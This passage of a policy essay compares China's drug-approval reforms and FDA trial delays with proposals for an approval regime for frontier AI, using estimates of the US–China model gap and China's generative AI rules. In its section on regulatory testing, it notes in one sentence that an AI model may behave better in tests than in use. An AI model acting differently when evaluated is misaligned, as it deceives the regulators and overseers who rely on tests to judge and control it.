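The argument about China also depends on the claim that the United States lost ground because its own system stayed slow. Starting a trial in the United States is slow, but most of the delay comes from steps other than the FDA's 30-day decision.

In a television interview (PharmTech, 2026), Marty Makary, as FDA commissioner, blamed negotiations with hospitals, ethics boards that repeat each other's reviews, and an inconsistent trial application process. The FDA directly controls only the last of these.

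Critics of the FDA still have a reasonable case that preparing an application takes too long. *As Early-Phase Trials Move Overseas, Experts Urge the U.S. to Act*, from the Duke Clinical Research Institute, traces much of the delay to work done before a company applies. The FDA requires extensive information on how a company makes and tests its drug, even for a small first trial. In Australia, a trial can start less than 70 days after the company submits its final protocol. Lighter paperwork is only part of the difference, because Australia also has quicker ethics reviews, simpler contracts and generous tax incentives.

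A permissive American rule encouraged developers to run trials abroad. Since 2008 the FDA has accepted data from foreign trials run without an American trial application, if they meet good clinical practice and the agency can inspect them. Bollyky (2026) told Congress that developers, who were already looking for lower costs and large numbers of untreated patients, "jumped on the chance" to run early studies abroad. China was one of the main beneficiaries. If the FDA had refused to accept the results, its slowness would not have driven so many trials to China.

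On 15 September the FDA formally launched the TrialBlazer pilot for companies preparing their first trial applications (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). It is too early for results.

Francisco Beca, a doctor at the AI clinical trial company QuantHealth, doubts that speed is the whole problem. "Regulatory speed does not necessarily equate to scientific success," he says in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (Bilodeau, 2026). He thinks companies often design their trials badly, which a faster review would not fix. His point is sound, though he has an interest in making it because QuantHealth sells help with trials.

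The United States can therefore learn less from China's reform than the comparison implies. China had thousands of applications waiting for a few dozen reviewers, and it could shorten the wait by hiring more reviewers. The United States has no such queue for trial applications. Even if the FDA answered every application on the day it arrived, companies would save only a month.

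## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

### China kept its approval gates

China never tried going without drug approval. It still required approval before clinical trials and again before sale, but it hired more reviewers, punished false data and borrowed from FDA practice. As a precedent for AI, the reform mostly supports giving a regulator enough competent staff.

China's 2015 reforms are awkward evidence against an FDA for AI because they sped up an existing approval process, whereas the United States would be adding one where it has only a voluntary framework. The Chinese figures cover no period without drug approval, so they cannot show what an industry gains from having no approval requirement.

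Opponents can reply that a new AI agency might start out as understaffed as the CFDA was before 2015. The history of American drug regulation partly supports them. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that it took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but the government did not require review before sale until the 1930s or proof of effectiveness until 1962. They also compare AI with banking, where government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022, far more oversight than AI developers face.

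A queue like China's seems unlikely while only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. But copies of old medicines filled much of the CFDA's queue, and an AI agency could create a similar problem by treating every modified version of a model as a new product. If it avoided that, its main shortage would probably be expertise. A poor start might also be easier to correct than in medicine, as Carpenter's preliminary draft *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that AI rules may be more reversible than rules in other fields.

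### What a review would cost in months

China's review period of 60 working days for a trial application is 84 calendar days, or about 2.8 months. If American models had to wait that long for release while Chinese developers kept working, the delay would use up 31% to 46% of the six-to-nine-month lead that David Sacks estimated in June.

Sacks was arguing against such reviews, so his estimate needs checking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures the American lead by testing models from both countries. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, on nine benchmarks, and used the results to estimate both the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI found that the American lead has tended to be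 about that long.

A newer estimate is much shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked at models whose trained weights anyone can download and found the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each one's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out in November.

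The table shows how much of each estimated lead a review would use up:

| American lead | 30-day review | 60-working-day review |
|---|---|---|
| 6–9 months (Sacks) | 11–16% | 31–46% |
| 8 months (US government tests) | 12% | 34% |
| 93 days (best open-weight model) | 32% | 90% |

Estimates of the gap depend heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro is about two months behind the American frontier in the company's own results and eight months behind in CAISI's tests, some of which are unpublished. Raschka relied on a single index, so his figure may make Chinese models look closer than they are. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer than any model in CAISI's comparison, so the American lead may really have shrunk.

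The American lead also varies by task. CAISI found DeepSeek's model within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, but on hacking challenges it scored 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at launch by Raschka's measure, yet it scored 32.2% in British and American cyberattack tests, against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Cybersecurity was the main reason the White House considered a veto in May. A review would probably use up less of the lead in cyberattack ability than the 93-day figure implies.

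All these percentages assume that only American developers lose time. Chinese developers might lose some too, because part of their progress depends on American models. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, emphasize distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs. A model still under review has no public outputs to train on, so a later American release could also slow Chinese developers, though it is unclear by how much.

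The percentages also assume that delaying a model's release by a month delays development by a month, which need not be true. A company could use a finished model internally during the review and start training the next one. Customers would then get each model 84 days late, but the delay would not grow from one model to the next. The company would still lose revenue and user feedback, which might slow its later work somewhat. Delays would accumulate much faster if the company had to stop development until each review ended.

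A rule on internal use could therefore delay AI progress more than a rule on release. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted, delayed it by 37 days. Each delay was more than twice as long as the wait, even though researchers kept working with slightly older models. The forecasting model is speculative, and these results do not measure how much a release review would delay progress.

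Anthropic also chose to put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a passage from Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". Six weeks is half the length of a 60-working-day review, and one of the leading companies evidently thought the benefits justified the delay. But a company can choose a convenient time for its own pause, which it could not do with a compulsory review.

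### Which companies a rule would bind

Chinese and American companies both need American approval to sell a drug in the United States, but they can move their early trials abroad. Similarly, an AI rule on selling models could cover foreign and American companies, but companies could avoid a rule on building models by moving that work abroad.

Requiring approval to release a model in the American market would resemble requiring a marketing application for a drug. Kimi's developer would need approval before selling its model to Americans, and an American company could not avoid the rule by moving its laboratory abroad. Requiring a licence for large training runs would be closer to requiring a clinical trial application. Carpenter and Ezell raise this possibility because someone could steal a dangerous model before its release. They also warn that laboratories and computing infrastructure might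 move to countries where requirements cost less to meet.

Current proposals include rules on both release and development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for AI legislation, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit and pacing the frontier. A government could require testing as a condition of release, but a speed limit would have to apply to development, so it would give companies more reason to move work abroad.

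Even a release rule would constrain foreign AI developers less than drug approval constrains foreign drugmakers. Patients usually need a prescription and often insurance to get a drug, and Carpenter and Ezell describe the insurance market as a de facto regulator of illegal products. Anyone can download an open-weight model without a prescription or insurance. An American veto would also not slow a Chinese developer serving customers elsewhere, and Sacks was worried about the race between the two countries, which extends well beyond the American market.

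### What an AI regulator would test

Supporters of an FDA for AI want a regulator to have a veto partly because it would change how companies behave. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, urged Congress in 2023 to create an FDA-like system that would evaluate large-scale AI deployments and balance their risks and benefits. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. The regulator usually sets a higher standard than the company would, so the company tests more. Drug companies also have a lasting reason to behave well, because much of their future profit depends on products that the regulator has yet to approve. AI developers would probably have a similar reason, since their models go out of date quickly, whereas under voluntary testing they have much less to lose by behaving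 badly.

Drug approval also relies on conditions that AI does not yet meet. A drug is an identifiable molecule, and regulators can combine data from thousands of patients because they all took the same thing. Regulators also know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have established ways to measure them. AI models have many uses, and other companies can change a model's abilities after its release by training it further or connecting it to new software. A regulator would have to decide which of these changes require another approval.

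It would also have to look for harms that nobody has yet seen. Carpenter and Ezell draw on the economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty, in which people can list possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. For AI, even the list may be incomplete. Developers and outside testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour through "red teaming", but they mostly test scenarios somebody has already imagined. Similarly, banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave better in a test than in use.

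This is a serious objection to an FDA for AI. Without accepted tests, an agency with a veto would have to rely heavily on its own judgement. It might block a useful model on a hunch, as Ross Marchand fears, or approve a dangerous one because it had passed an irrelevant test. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk may be the most important obstacle to approval regulation, but that better testing and experience with lighter rules could help overcome it.

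Chinese reviewers shortened the queue of drug applications by judging a familiar kind of evidence faster. The comparison with AI is weakened because an AI agency would first have to work out what evidence it needed, and hiring more reviewers would not settle that.

The length of drug development is also a poor guide to how long an AI review would take. Carpenter and Ezell write that the main cost of approval regulation comes from the required experiments, not the agency's decision. Drug trials take years largely because researchers have to treat patients and see what happens to them. Many AI tests are much quicker. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published its results on 1 May. The evaluation mostly measured the model's ability, which is easier to assess than its safety, but it suggests that a government could complete some useful tests within a 30-day review. If a convincing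 safety test took much longer, the percentages in the table would be too low.

### Who bears the harm

Patients bear most of the harm from both kinds of mistake in drug approval. Some take a dangerous drug that the regulator should have rejected, and others die because a drug that would have saved them was delayed or never approved. Alex Tabarrok calls these unseen deaths the "invisible graveyard". Patients can also decide, with a doctor's advice, whether a drug's likely benefit justifies its risk.

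AI can harm people who never agreed to use it. An AI-assisted cyberattack could shut down the computers of a hospital that had nothing to do with the model or its developer. Carpenter and Ezell call such risks "highly diffusive and contagious", and warn that the most severe harms could create conditions that are hard to escape. A regulator also cannot recall every copy of an open-weight model the way it can withdraw an approved drug. These differences are probably the best reason to require approval for some AI models even if drug approval is too strict.

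There are two good replies. Delay can also harm third parties, for example if the hospital's security staff have to wait for a model that would have found the weakness first. And an American review offers limited protection if a similar Chinese model soon becomes available to everyone. On Raschka's figures, that could happen in about three months, though the government cyber tests suggest a longer gap for the relevant abilities. Even three months could be useful if software companies spent them fixing weaknesses, but that would depend on the government giving defenders access to the model during the review.

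### China's rules for its own AI companies

Chinese developers also have to go through a regulator before they offer many AI services to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Formally this is a filing, but in practice companies have needed clearance before a full public launch. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after the authorities had cleared it.

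The Chinese review deals heavily with speech. The measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Under a technical document issued by China's cybersecurity standards committee in early 2024, at least 90% of a model's sampled answers had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it was supposed to refuse. Such pass marks are easier to set when a government has already decided what a model may say. They would not help much in deciding whether a model could assist a major cyberattack.

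The 2023 measures do not apply to research, or to models that a company does not offer to the public in China. They therefore do not require a Chinese company to complete the filing before it trains a model, uses it internally or serves customers abroad. This leaves much of the work that matters in an AI race outside the rule.

China is therefore a poor example of an unregulated rival. Its developers have come within months of the best American models while the government controlled many of their public launches at home. This suggests that a country can control releases without stopping its developers from catching up, though they might have progressed faster without the controls. A leading company may also lose more from a delay than a follower that can learn from models already on the market.

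### Common standards

When China's drug regulator joined the ICH in 2017, it could adopt technical standards that other regulators already used, so a company could prepare much of the same evidence for several countries. AI has no equivalent rules for deciding whether an advanced model is safe enough to release. Carpenter and Ezell found in 2024 that developers' evaluation practices were still largely unstandardised, although standards bodies in the United States and Europe had begun work on testing guidelines.

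Governments have started to cooperate on testing. After Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, the United States, Japan and Canada created similar bodies. An international network of such institutes began work in November 2024, but China was not among its founding members. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 show that governments can examine a rival country's model without that country's help, at least when the developer makes the model available. They cannot test a model this way if a Chinese company keeps it private.

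Carpenter and Ezell think common minimum rules would matter far more for AI than for medicine, because harm from a model can spread across borders. They also see a drawback: countries that all adopt the same rules learn less from one another's experiments. People who want a long slowdown, though, may need an agreement with China. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slower development. He writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the American lead is "nowhere near that long".

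Competition between countries does not always lead to weaker rules. European drug regulators long accepted less demanding trials and shorter summaries of the data than the FDA did. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe later moved towards the American approach, and that many observers now consider Europe's rules stricter than America's. China also raised its standards for trial data as it sped up approval. AI developers might likewise accept common rules if approval in one country made it easier to sell in others, but no government can yet offer them that.
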